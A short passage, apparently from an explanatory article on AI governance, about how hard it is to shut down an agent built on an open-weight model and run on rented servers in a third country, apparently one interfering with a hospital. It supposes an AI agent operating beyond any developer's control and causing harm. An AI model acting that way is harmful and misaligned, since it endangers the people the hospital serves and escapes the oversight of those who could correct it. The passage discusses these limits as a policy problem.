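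Even the developer may be unable to stop an agent built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If an unknown user ran a Chinese open-weight model on rented servers in a third country, Beijing and the developer might not know that the agent existed. Beijing could still help by identifying the model and sharing what its specialists knew about it, but only the owner of the servers or the hospital's technicians could cut the connection.
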